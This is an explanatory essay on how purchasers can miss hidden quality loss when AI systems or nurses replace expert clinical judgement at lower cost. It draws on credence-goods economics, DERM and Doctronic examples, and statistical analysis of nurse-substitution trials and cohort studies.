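# Detecting hidden quality loss when AI replaces expert judgement at lower cost

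## Why a purchaser may not see that quality has fallen

Hospitals, health services, insurers and firms have begun to give AI systems work that until recently needed an expert's judgement, such as reading a scan, sorting referrals or renewing a prescription. This is a form of substitution, in which a cheaper clinician or an AI system takes over a task that one kind of expert used to do. Substitution can lower the cost per case or shorten the queue, but it may also cause hidden quality loss, which is a fall in quality that does not show up in the information a payer ordinarily has.

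Skin cancer referrals in England are one example. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what to use, conditionally recommended an AI tool called DERM for adults with suspected skin cancer. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows services to use it while researchers gather more evidence over three years. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens and upload the picture, according to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*. If DERM classifies the lesion as cancerous or pre-cancerous, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely. If the result is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with written advice. Services can choose whether to have a professional check benign results,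 according to Building Better Healthcare's *AI skin cancer detection system gets recommended for conditional NHS use*. Patients with black or brown skin get an extra check because the tool's accuracy for them is less certain.

*NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024) describes an NHS report on more than 33,500 patients, which estimated a saving of £86 per case. The tool's negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who have no cancer, was 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients face to face. These figures don't suggest a loss of quality, and there may be none. But a health service can check the saving more easily than the predictive value. Its accountants can compare the £86 with their own books within a year, while checking the 99.8% requires finding out what happened to the patients the tool cleared.

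### Services whose quality the buyer cannot judge

Here, the purchaser is whoever pays for the judgement and chooses the supplier, such as a patient, an insurer, a hospital, a health service or a firm. Quality is how often judgements are right, with more harmful errors counting for more. The most important error in what follows is a miss (a false negative), where the decision-maker judges that a case needs no action when it does. The opposite error is a false alarm.

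Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) explains why medical quality is hard to buy. Patients cannot test medical care before consuming it, and few have the same severe illness often enough to learn from experience. The doctor also knows far more than the patient about what a treatment is likely to do. Arrow argued that societies respond by building institutions outside the market, including licensing and a professional ethic that puts the patient's welfare ahead of the sale. But he noted that licensing laws could keep costly physicians on tasks that use only a small fraction of their training and that cheaper people could do. This is still a reasonable argument for replacing experts with cheaper substitutes.

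Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, used the term "credence goods" for services whose quality a buyer cannot judge even afterwards. By contrast, a buyer can judge clothes by looking at them and wine by drinking it. Car repairs are the standard example of a credence good, and medical and legal advice belong in the same class.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways a seller can exploit a customer who knows less about the service they need. The seller can provide too little (undertreatment), provide too much (overtreatment), or charge for something the customer never received (overcharging). The paper also identifies two protections. Under verifiability, the customer can check which service the seller performed, as when a mechanic hands over the replaced part. Under liability, the seller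 is responsible if the problem persists. With either protection, market prices can keep sellers honest if some further conditions hold.

Both protections weaken when the service is a judgement by an AI system. A hospital can verify that the software processed a scan, but this does not show whether the result was correct. Liability requires somebody to notice the failure and prove it. The theory also has a gap, because Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside the possibility that experts differ privately in how well they diagnose. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses language models as the experts in laboratory markets, but still gives every expert a perfectly accurate diagnosis. The seller in this literature knows the truth and may cheat, whereas even an honest supplier of AI judgement may not know how many cases its product misses.

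### Why cutting unmeasured quality pays

Even an honest supplier has an incentive to cut costs in ways the contract does not rule out. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyses this incentive, with private prisons as its main application. A government pays a contractor a fixed price, but the contract specifies only part of the service because the government cannot foresee everything. The contractor can then hire fewer or cheaper guards without breaching the contract.

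In the model the supplier puts effort *e* into cutting costs. The effort saves *c*(*e*) and lowers quality by an amount worth *b*(*e*) to the purchaser. On a fixed price the supplier keeps the whole saving and bears none of the damage, so it carries on until the last unit of effort saves only as much as it costs. For society as a whole the right place to stop comes earlier, where the saving minus the damage just covers the effort:

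*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1

The primes mean "the change from one more unit of effort". The supplier uses the same condition without *b*′. Suppose a further £1,000 of effort would save £1,200 but do £500 of damage to quality. The supplier goes ahead because it gains £200, although supplier and purchaser together lose £300.

The same reasoning applies to AI. A supplier can switch to a smaller model, or raise the threshold for sending a case to a human, without breaching a contract that specifies only a price per case and a turnaround time. A hospital department on a fixed budget has the same incentive to save money when it decides how many of the AI's results its own doctors will review.

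In Hart and colleagues' model, contracting out always lowers costs but can either raise or lower quality, because a contractor also has a stronger reason than a public employee to find improvements and sell them to the government. The model assumes that purchaser and supplier can both see quality but cannot easily prove it to a court. When quality loss is hidden, that assumption fails. A purchaser who cannot see an improvement will not pay extra for it, so the supplier is no longer rewarded for improving quality but is still rewarded for cutting costs. Competition would restore the incentive to improve if customers could assess quality for themselves, an assumption that Hart and colleagues thought plausible for education and probably wrong for health.

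### Four forms of AI substitution

How far a purchaser is exposed depends on what the AI replaces, and on who is still in a position to catch its errors.

The most cautious way to replace expert judgement with AI is to use it in place of only the second of two readers. British breast screening uses two readers for each mammogram, and *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites that is testing whether software can replace one of them. A human still looks at every image, but the service could miss cancers that the first reader overlooks and a second human would have found. The AI's accuracy on those images therefore matters more than its average accuracy.

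A bolder arrangement lets the AI clear low-risk cases without a clinician seeing them. DERM works this way in services that skip the check on benign results. Its maker, Skin Analytics, describes the discharge of benign cases "with no clinician input" in its *NICE Resource Impact Tool*. This gives experts more time for the remaining patients, but a missed diagnosis in the cleared group will come to light only if the patient comes back.

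An AI that decides alone also takes the positive action, such as renewing a prescription. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through the company Doctronic for $4 per renewal, under a programme that lets the state waive some of its rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a plan in which doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and brings in a clinician only when its own rules require one.

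In the last form, the AI makes the decision and a human signs it. Doctronic's pilot began this way. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* required a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase. One of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". Radiology is moving in the same direction. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, June 2026) covers a tool from Aidoc that drafts the text of chest X-ray reports.

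The value of a signature depends on whether the signer would have caught an error, and the purchaser's records do not show that. They look the same whether a doctor thought hard about each case or clicked through them. Fierce Healthcare reported that in Doctronic's first five months, the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew prescriptions. They rejected, or at least had doubts about, the other 9%. When doctors stop reviewing recommendations before they are sent, recommendations like those 9% go straight to the pharmacy, and once all review ends, nobody records a disagreement.

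### An example with 100,000 cases

A large loss of quality can be hard to see. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 cases, 1,000 have the condition the expert is looking for. The expert misses 10% of those 1,000 and the AI misses 15%.

| | Expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Cases with the condition | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misses | 100 | 150 |
| Misses per 1,000 cases | 1.0 | 1.5 |

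The AI misses 50% more cases than the expert, which is a clinically serious decline. But that adds only one missed case for every 2,000 people examined.

If the AI saved £86 per case, as Philpott reported for DERM, 100,000 cases would save £8.6 million, or £172,000 for each of the 50 extra misses. (The £86 only illustrates the scale; there is no sign that DERM performs like the invented AI.) Some purchasers would accept that exchange, and they might be right to, since £8.6 million buys a good deal of care for other patients, but a purchaser who sees the saving and not the misses makes the exchange without knowing it.

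Negative predictive value, the usual summary statistic, does little to reveal a fall in quality. If the expert and the AI both raise false alarms on 10% of the 99,000 healthy people, the expert's negative predictive value is 99.89% and the AI's is 99.83%. It would still be 99.4% for a reader who missed half of all cases, and 99.0% for one who declared all 100,000 people healthy.

The statistic also changes with case mix, meaning how ill or complex each provider's cases are. If the same expert, with the same 10% miss rate, sees a group in which one person in ten has the condition, the negative predictive value drops from 99.9% to 98.8%, even though the expert's skill has not changed. So the gap between DERM's 99.8% and the dermatologists' 98.9% is evidence about accuracy only if the two groups of patients were about equally likely to have cancer.

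### Four reasons a loss stays hidden

Errors are rare, so a purchaser may not notice when they become more common. A clinic that handles 2,000 cases a year will see about 20 people with the condition. The expert would miss two of them and the AI three, and no manager could distinguish one extra miss a year from chance. For the same reason, a clean record is weak evidence that quality has held. Nonalgorithmic cites data that Doctronic gave the state showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September 2026. Doctronic has reported no adverse events. At the rates in the clinic example, an expert who handled 600 cases would have about a 55% chance of missing none, and the less accurate AI would have about a 41% chance.

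Pooling cases from many clinics helps when misses are rare. Over 100,000 cases, chance would move the expert's 100 misses by about ten either way and the AI's 150 by about twelve, so a gap of 50 would stand out. But someone has to count the misses, which the remaining reasons make difficult.

Harm is often delayed. A tumour missed on a mammogram may appear as an interval cancer, one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. This can take years. A repeat prescription that should have prompted a blood test may harm the patient slowly. The purchaser saves money from the first invoice, so a review of the contract after twelve months covers a full year of savings but only the earliest part of the harm.

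The purchaser of a cheaper service may not pay for the harm it causes. A screening programme that misses a cancer does not usually pay for the chemotherapy. The bill can fall to a hospital, or to another insurer if the patient has changed plans, while the patient and family may lose earnings and suffer worse health. Even within one organisation, the loss can appear in a different department's accounts. When researchers compared nurse practitioners with doctors in US veterans' emergency departments, they found part of the difference in cost in later hospital stays. The manager who chose the cheaper service can therefore report a real saving in good faith.

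The hardest obstacle is that often nobody learns whether the judgement was right. A doctor who suspects cancer orders a biopsy and finds out, but a patient whose doctor sees nothing wrong goes home untested. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the truth becomes known only for the cases that the decision-maker chose to act on. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's car owner can at least observe whether the car still breaks down, but a person with a small melanoma and a letter saying that the mole is benign feels well. If the cancer surfaces later, perhaps at a different hospital, the doctors there will treat it but have no particular reason to trace it back to an image that a machine cleared eighteen months earlier.

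Selective labels also bias the information that purchasers receive. False alarms lead to appointments, biopsies and complaints, which cost money and leave records, while misses leave hardly any records. A purchaser who tunes a system using these records will push for fewer false alarms, and in most diagnostic systems a stricter threshold for raising an alarm leads to more misses.

### What nurses can teach about AI, and where the comparison fails

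The best long record of substitution comes from medicine before AI. When Arrow wrote in 1963, only the Soviet Union had a lower grade of medical practitioner, the feldsher, who worked mainly in rural districts. Over the following decades, health systems elsewhere gave nurses and other clinicians a growing share of doctors' work. Their motives were much the same as those of today's purchasers of AI, and the worry about quality was much the same too. Researchers have studied the results for some fifty years, using randomised trials, patient ratings and comparisons of large patient records. Because they applied different methods to the same kind of substitution, their studies provide evidence about the methods as well as about nurses.

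Those methods may not all transfer from nurses to AI. A hospital with an unusually poor record stands out against its neighbours because nurses make different mistakes, but clinics that run the same software share its blind spots, so there may be no better clinic to compare with. A second AI system is not a reliable check either. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that this also undermines liability, since a failure is hardest to prove exactly when it happens if the reviewer's model shares the supplier's blind spot. This evidence comes from language models on test questions, and image classifiers may behave differently. Uniformity does give purchasers one advantage,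 which is that anyone with access to the software can run the same stored cases through it more often than a nurse would accept.

Such a test result can go out of date overnight, though. A nurse's skill changes over months and years, but a supplier may patch an AI model at any time, or compress it to run it more cheaply. Sarantinos (2026) observes in *The Graded Kilobyte* that tests from before a model's release cannot reveal any such change. A three-year trial may therefore describe a version that nobody uses any more.

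At $4 for a renewal, a doctor's careful second look costs more than the service it checks, so a purchaser who wants assurance has to give back part of the saving. Low prices also attract people who would not have gone to a doctor, which changes the case mix. If easy access doubles the 100,000 cases in the example to 200,000, and all the newcomers are healthy, the AI still misses 150 people, but its rate falls to 0.75 misses per 1,000 cases. That looks better than the expert's old rate of 1.0, even though the AI still misses 50 more people than the expert would.

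## Randomised trials of nurses in place of doctors

Comparing how nurses' and doctors' patients fare can mislead, because nurses and doctors rarely see the same patients. In one study of sore throats, people chose whom to consult, and the nurses ended up with younger and probably less ill patients. If those patients recovered sooner, the nurses' care would be only part of the reason. *Systematic review of whether nurse practitioners working in primary care can provide equivalent care* (Horrocks and colleagues, 2002) covered 23 observational studies and 11 randomised trials. Some of the observational studies let patients choose whom to see, and others compared nurses and doctors who worked in different clinics or at different times of year.

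In a randomised trial, patients are assigned at random to a nurse or a doctor. If the groups are large enough, they will contain roughly the same mix of ages and illnesses, and of things nobody recorded, such as how long people wait before seeking help. Any later difference between the groups must come from the care or from chance, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

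Randomisation therefore keeps differences in case mix from biasing the comparison, but a trial can still miss rare errors, slow harm and undiagnosed disease. Whether researchers detect these problems depends on how many patients they enrol, how long they follow them and what they measure.

### Burlington, Ontario

*The Burlington Randomized Trial of the Nurse Practitioner* (Spitzer and Sackett, 1974) reports a trial that ran from July 1971 to July 1972. Two family doctors in suburban Ontario shared their practice with two nurse practitioners, who are nurses with extra training in diagnosis and treatment. The researchers randomly assigned whole families to the doctors or the nurses. They assigned twice as many to the doctors because they judged that a nurse could manage about half a doctor's caseload. The doctors kept 1,058 families (2,796 people), and the nurses became the first point of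 contact for 540 families (1,529 people).

Interviewers questioned 817 of these people before and after the trial year. Afterwards, 86% of the nurses' patients and 88% of the doctors' had unimpaired mobility, sight and hearing, and 90% of each group could carry out their daily activities. The researchers also checked how the clinicians had managed ten "indicator conditions", chosen to represent the rest of the practice's work. The nurses managed 69% of 167 episodes adequately and the doctors 66% of 225. With so few episodes, the nurses could have been anywhere from six percentage points worse than the doctors to twelve points better.

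Deaths were rarer still. Four of the nurses' patients and 18 of the doctors' patients died during the year. Spitzer and Sackett described this as "a similar mortality experience", although the doctors' patients died at more than twice the rate. A rough calculation puts the true ratio of the death rate among the nurses' patients to that among the doctors' between 0.14 and 1.2, so chance could explain the gap. But the researchers also could not have ruled out chance if the nurses' patients had died at one and a half times the rate of the doctors' patients.

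The Burlington nurses managed only 67% of their patients entirely by themselves and asked a doctor for advice on the others, according to Horrocks and colleagues.

### Mundinger's trial in New York

Mary Mundinger, dean of Columbia University's nursing school, led a trial of nurses who were much more independent. Her team recruited adults who had come to an emergency department or urgent care centre in New York between 1995 and 1997 and had no regular doctor. The team randomly assigned them to a clinic with seven nurse practitioners or to one of four clinics with 17 doctors. The nurses could prescribe, refer and admit patients to hospital on the same terms as the doctors. Under state rules, a doctor met each nurse once or twice a year to discuss cases.

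*Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners*, by Keegan, summarises the results, which *JAMA* published in January 2000. The team analysed 1,316 patients, 806 with the nurses and 510 with the doctors. After six months the groups did not differ on a standard health questionnaire or on tests for asthma and diabetes. Among patients with high blood pressure, the lower (diastolic) reading averaged 82 in the nurses' group and 85 in the doctors', a small difference in the nurses' favour. The two groups used health services about equally over the first year.

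Harold Sox, an internist at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center, wrote an editorial in the same issue of *JAMA*. He called the study "a remarkable accomplishment", according to Medical Economics, but found the case that nurse practitioners and doctors were interchangeable "far from convincing". He thought six months was too short to test competence across the whole of primary care. According to FPM's *Monitor* (2000), he also objected that the trial did not compare how well the clinicians made diagnoses or cared for patients with several complex problems, which he saw as the hallmarks of independent practice. The patients were also unusual, since most were Hispanic women in their forties.

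Mundinger agreed that a longer trial with more varied patients would have been better, but she argued that nurses who could improve the health of a poor, mostly non-English-speaking population in six months could probably do a good job with anyone. That conclusion seems hasty because the trial had no untreated group, so the improvement may have come from having any regular clinician at all. Her argument also leaves out Sox's point about diagnosis.

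The team followed some patients for two years. Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues (2018) report in *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* that this analysis covered 406 people who had received primary care only from their assigned clinic and had come back at least once. The groups again had similar health and saw specialists about equally often. The doctors' patients averaged 2.5 primary care visits, and the nurses' patients averaged 1.8.

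The follow-up only partly answered Sox's complaint about time. Its 406 patients were less than a third of those in the main analysis, and they had selected themselves by staying. Anyone who left after a bad experience, or whose illness another clinic eventually recognised, dropped out of the comparison, so it no longer had the full protection of randomisation. The follow-up did not address diagnosis or complex illness, because the researchers measured much the same outcomes in the same kind of patient.

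### What the Cochrane reviews found

One trial in one city can mislead, so reviewers pool many. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, published a review of primary care by Laurant and colleagues in 2018. It includes 18 randomised trials from seven countries. *Substitution of nurses for physicians in the hospital setting* (Butler, Kirwan and Mc Carthy, 2026) covers 82 trials with 28,041 participants, on wards and in outpatient clinics.

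Both reviews report risk ratios, which divide the risk under nurses by the risk under doctors. A ratio of 1 means equal risk, and 1.10 means the event is 10% more common under nurses. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Trials | People | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, primary care | 8 | 36,529 | 0.77 | 0.57–1.03 |
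| Hospital admissions, primary care | 3 | 16,466 | 1.04 | 0.78–1.39 |
| Deaths, hospital care | 19 | 8,239 | 1.03 | 0.87–1.21 |
| Patient safety events, hospital care | 31 | 14,437 | 0.92 | 0.84–1.01 |

The reviewers rated the primary care figure for deaths, which appears to favour nurses, as low-certainty evidence. It also relies heavily on one trial of telephone advice outside surgery hours, in which nurses could pass calls to a doctor. That trial's study period was a week at most, so the figure is weak evidence about long-term care. When Laurant and colleagues left the trial out, the ratio moved from 0.77 to 0.56 and the interval widened, which implies that the trial had supplied about two-thirds of the statistical weight.

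Nurses did better than doctors on some measures. In primary care, their patients had slightly lower blood pressure. Cochrane's *What are the effects of hospital care delivered by a nurse* lists possible gains in physical and psychological function, diabetes and eczema, and in assessing patients accurately, following recommended practice and finding polyps (growths that can become cancerous). These gains were small or uncertain, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that nurses are simply a weaker version of doctors.

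The extra time nurses spent with patients may explain some of the gains. In four primary care trials, nurses' consultations lasted 39% longer on average than doctors'. In a Dutch trial of diabetes care, the nurses' patients made 6.1 visits and the doctors' patients 2.8. The nurses stepped up treatment for 83% of the patients whose blood sugar was too high, compared with 50% for the doctors.

The extra time also reduces the savings. If only time is counted, a nurse who takes 39% longer is cheaper only if an hour of the nurse's work costs less than about 72% of an hour of a doctor's. Butler and colleagues found that nurses cost less in 17 of the 36 hospital trials that reported direct costs. In nine they cost more, because of longer consultations, more referrals or more prescriptions. In Burlington, the annual cost per patient was $297 in the nurses' group and $286 in the doctors' group. In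 a Dutch trial of common complaints, direct healthcare costs were about €32 a patient with nurses and €40 with doctors. Laurant and colleagues rated the certainty of the primary care evidence on cost as very low.

Many of these trials did not test what happens when a purchaser hires nurses at lower pay and then holds them to the doctors' shorter appointments.

### Why "no difference found" does not mean "equal"

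Researchers usually start by assuming that two treatments are equally good, then test whether the data contradict this. If not, they report no significant difference. This is a sensible way to test a new drug, because a company with a useless drug will usually fail to show a benefit. It works badly for substitution, where the purchaser hopes to find no difference, because smaller and sloppier trials are more likely to produce that result.

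Horrocks and colleagues report that in a pilot study of minor injuries at Glasgow Royal Infirmary, nurse practitioners and doctors each saw 102 patients as a group, and each group missed one injury. With one miss in 102, the true rate in either group could have been as high as about 5%. The nurses could have been several times worse or better than the doctors, and a pilot of that size would often have produced the same result.

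A non-inferiority trial reverses the burden of proof. Before the trial begins, the researchers set a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they will accept. They then assume that the substitute is worse by at least that much and test whether the data contradict this. If the unfavourable end of the confidence interval falls short of the margin, they call the substitute non-inferior. If it reaches the margin, they have not shown non-inferiority, however close the averages are. A small trial will usually fail this test, and should, because its wide confidence interval leaves room for an unacceptable worsening.

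Whether the hospital results for deaths are acceptable depends on the margin chosen. The best estimate is a 3% rise under nurses, with an interval from a 13% fall to a 21% rise. These results pass a margin of 25% but fail one of 20% or 10%. At an invented rate of 30 deaths per 1,000 patients under doctors, a 21% rise would mean about six more deaths per 1,000. A rise near 3% fits the data better than one near 21%, so the upper limit is not a forecast. But a hospital could not promise its patients that deaths would rise by no more than 10% on this evidence alone.

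A South African trial of HIV treatment, with 812 patients, raises the same problem. Treatment failed in some way for 48% of the nurses' patients and 44% of the doctors'. The ratio of failure rates over time, nurses to doctors, was 1.09, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.33. Nurses' care would therefore count as non-inferior under a margin of 1.40 but not under 1.25. The right margin depends on how much extra failure is worth accepting in exchange for treating more people, which is not a statistical question.

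Researchers also have to state the margin in the right units. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, the expert missed 1.0 case per 1,000 people examined. Suppose a trial allowed the substitute to make half a percentage point more errors than the expert, which is five more per 1,000 people. A substitute that missed half of the people with the condition would miss 5.0 per 1,000, only four more than the expert, so it would pass in a large enough trial.

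### How large a trial would need to be

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, and they commonly accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. For two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, these choices fix the number of patients needed in each group (or "arm") of the trial:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

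The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, counted in both directions, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference the researchers want to detect. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the required size of the trial.

If the expert misses 1.0 per 1,000 and the AI misses 1.5, the formula gives about 78,000 people in each arm, or more than 150,000 in all. The expected number of misses is 78 in the expert's arm and 117 in the AI's. The trials of nurses are much smaller.

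| | People with nurses | People with doctors | Misses expected at 1.5 per 1,000 (nurses) | Misses expected at 1.0 per 1,000 (doctors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burlington | 1,529 | 2,796 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Mundinger, six months | 806 | 510 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| All 82 hospital trials, if split evenly | 14,020 | 14,020 | 21 | 14 |
| Trial with 80% power | 78,000 | 78,000 | 117 | 78 |

Even if every patient in all 82 hospital trials had gone into one trial of this question, its power would have been only about 22%. The researchers would have overlooked a 50% increase in misses nearly four times out of five. (The comparison is generous, since the trials covered many different conditions and most of them did not count misses at all.)

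These trials were adequately planned for what their designers wanted to know. In a British trial of nurses treating minor illness, the researchers calculated that 1,060 valid responses would be enough to detect a small shift in scores. In a later trial of telephone triage, a nurse or doctor phoned patients who wanted a same-day appointment. The target was 7,046 patients per group, and the main outcome was how many further contacts patients had with the practice. Only a few trials in medicine, such as the British trial of AI in breast screening with 700,000 women, reach the necessary scale.

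Mundinger's two-year follow-up was too small to detect even a doubling of a fairly common bad outcome. If 5% of the doctors' patients had the outcome, detecting a rise to 10% among the nurses' patients would take about 430 patients in each group, and the whole follow-up had 406.

A strict non-inferiority trial needs even more people. Suppose the AI and the expert both have a true miss rate of 1.0 case per 1,000. Researchers need about 63,000 people per arm to rule out an excess of 0.5 misses per 1,000, and about 1.6 million per arm to rule out an excess of 0.1 per 1,000, a 10% rise.

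The trial must be this large almost entirely because the condition is rare. Among people who have it, the expert misses 10% and the AI 15%, and about 680 of them per arm would be enough to detect that difference. But if one person in a hundred has the condition, researchers must recruit about 68,000 people per arm to include 680 who have it, and must then identify all 680, including those the clinician cleared.

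### Few clinicians, selected patients and doctors within reach

The number of patients makes these trials look more informative than they are, because each had so few clinicians. Burlington had two nurses and two doctors. A trial in St John's, Newfoundland, had one of each, and the South African HIV trial had four of each. If one of two nurses happens to be excellent, the nurses' group does well, regardless of how good nurses are in general.

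Statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, to estimate how much information a trial loses when patients share a clinician. Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ* is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. Each Burlington nurse had about 765 patients. If only 1% of the variation lay between clinicians, the design effect would be about 8.6, and the nurses' 1,529 patients would provide as much information as 177 independent ones. Laurant and colleagues advise future researchers to recruit more clinicians rather than more patients. Trials of AI differ in this respect because the one system tested is the one the purchaser will use, at least until the supplier changes it.

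The patients were also selected, often by who agreed to take part and who stayed. About a third of the people Mundinger's team randomised never came to their first appointment, and those who stayed differed from the rest at the start. In the telephone triage trial, 10 of the 15 practices first assigned to nurse triage withdrew, and the researchers replaced them from a waiting list. Practices that disliked the idea, perhaps with good reason, were therefore less likely to be included in the results.

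*Substitution of physicians by nurses in primary care* (Martínez-González, Djalali and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 24 trials, 13 of which had lost at least a fifth of their patients or data. Only ten had enough patients to reach their planned power on even one outcome. When all the trials were pooled, patients treated by nurses had fewer deaths and hospital admissions. In the trials with better methods, the rates of both were higher under nurses, but these differences were weaker or not statistically significant. The pooled results alone may therefore overstate the advantage of nurses, because some of it may come from weak trials.

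Doctors were usually available too. Martínez-González and colleagues found that nurses had full clinical independence in only three trials. In 19 others, nurses made many decisions themselves but had some contact with doctors, for instance to sign prescriptions or discuss cases. In a Spanish trial, nurses settled 86% of consultations without passing the patient to a doctor. These trials measured how well nurses work with a doctor available. A purchaser who then removes the doctor loses whatever mistakes the doctor was catching, and the trial's average result doesn't show how many there were.

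In some trials, the nurses also had written protocols or decision software that the doctors lacked. In a British trial of arthritis care, the nurses had 30 minutes for each appointment and the rheumatologists had 15. These were sensible ways to run a nurse-led service, but they make it impossible to separate the effect of the clinician's skill from that of the extra time and support.

The most serious limit may be the choice of outcomes. Of the 16 primary care trials that reported patients' health, 13 used patients' own reports, which cannot include a disease that nobody has found. Follow-up was often short, and several trials of same-day appointments followed patients for only two weeks. Randomisation does not solve the selective labels problem unless researchers check the cleared patients in both arms.

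A few trials did check for missed abnormalities. In a 1975 American trial of well-baby care, paediatricians examined the children at 15 months, whatever the regular clinician had concluded. They found undetected abnormalities in 6 of the 103 children seen by nurse practitioners and 21 of the 143 seen by doctors. The nurses missed proportionally fewer, but the examiners knew who had treated each child, and the nurses and doctors worked in different settings.

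*Care of minor injuries by emergency nurse practitioners or junior doctors* (Sakr and colleagues, 1999) compared the work of nurse practitioners and junior doctors with the judgement of more senior doctors, using 1,453 patients in an accident and emergency department. Nurse practitioners read 97.2% of X-rays correctly and junior doctors 96.6%. This measure is much more useful to a purchaser of AI image reading than a health questionnaire. But the nurses were compared with junior doctors, so they could do as well and still fall short of a consultant.

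### Why a large loss is still unlikely

Defenders of substitution can fairly reply that if nurses were much worse at these tasks, a bad result should have appeared somewhere by now, despite these weaknesses. The trials cover five decades, many health systems, and nurses with different training and supervision, so different flaws would have had to hide a large difference every time. Some of the doctors involved also had every reason to look for failure. Yet the pooled ratios for deaths and safety events are close to 1 or favour the nurses, and the results behind each figure vary no more than chance would produce. A 50% rise in deaths is well outside the confidence interval in both Cochrane reviews.

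This argument succeeds for a large loss in judgement but is weaker for a moderate one, because most deaths do not depend on whether a particular clinician judged correctly. Suppose that one hospital death in twenty does. If nurses got those judgements wrong 50% more often, total deaths would rise by only 2.5%, which is too small to detect with an interval from 0.87 to 1.21. Safety events are more closely tied to the clinician's own decisions, and their upper limit of 1.01 is reassuring, but the evidence is of low certainty and only events that somebody notices can be counted.

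Pooling also does not correct weaknesses that the trials share. If a doctor is available in almost every trial, adding more trials gives a more precise estimate of how nurses perform with a doctor available. The studies of babies, X-rays and polyps help more here than another large pool of questionnaires would, because they tested detection directly and the nurses did about as well as the doctors.

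So the reply holds for the work that researchers have tested: following up known chronic illness, treating minor complaints and injuries, and running defined hospital clinics, usually with a doctor available. But few trials checked whether nurses and doctors reached the right diagnosis for patients like Sox's, who arrive with several illnesses at once and no diagnosis. Mistakes in diagnosing these patients are among the most likely to cause serious harm and the hardest for a purchaser to detect.

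## Cohort studies and natural experiments on who treats the patient

The trials of nurses were too small to detect a modest rise in rare errors, but hospitals and insurers already hold records on millions of patients. In a cohort study, researchers group these patients by who treated them and compare what happened next. Such studies are inexpensive and large enough to detect small differences. But nobody assigned the patients at random, so part of any difference may come from case mix, meaning differences between the patients in each group.

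### Adjusting for how ill the patients were

Researchers often study the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) because it runs the country's largest integrated health system and keeps detailed electronic records. Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Intermediate Diabetes Outcomes in Patients Managed by Physicians, Nurse Practitioners, or Physician*, followed 368,481 veterans taking diabetes medicine. Their test results in 2013 were almost identical whether they had mostly seen a doctor, a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant (a clinician with less medical training than a doctor) in 2012. Nurse practitioners' patients averaged 0.05 percentage points lower than doctors' patients on HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, and their systolic blood pressure differed by less than 0.1 points.

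The researchers weighted the patients to make the groups comparable. If only one in five patients with a certain age and medical history saw a nurse practitioner, each of those who did counted five times. The weighted groups then resemble each other on everything in the calculation, but they may still differ on things nobody recorded, such as how well people follow advice.

The study is strong evidence that nurse practitioners manage known diabetes about as well as doctors do. It doesn't show how well either group diagnoses diabetes, because every patient in it already had a diagnosis and a prescription. If a clinician missed a patient's diabetes, that patient would not have been in the study, so the mistake would not have worsened the clinician's results.

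Adjusted comparisons of cost have conflicted. *Impact Of Physicians, Nurse Practitioners, And Physician Assistants On Utilization And Costs* found that total costs for medically complex veterans with diabetes were 6–7% lower when their main clinician was a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. *Targeting Value-based Care with Physician-led Care Teams*, by Batson, Crosby and Fitzpatrick, reports the opposite result at Hattiesburg Clinic, a doctor-led group in Mississippi. The clinic had responded to a shortage of doctors by increasing its nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 26 in 2005 to 118. It then examined the 2017–2019 costs of its patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

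The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, publicised the results. Its *Physician CEO uncovers the value of doctor-led health care teams* reports that patients whose main clinician was not a doctor cost $43 more per month than doctors' patients, and $119 more after adjustment for patient complexity. If every patient saw a non-doctor, that would cost the clinic an extra $28.5 million a year. The gap widened because, as a speaker explained in the AMA's *Scope of Practice*, the non-doctors generally had the less complex patients, who should have cost less.

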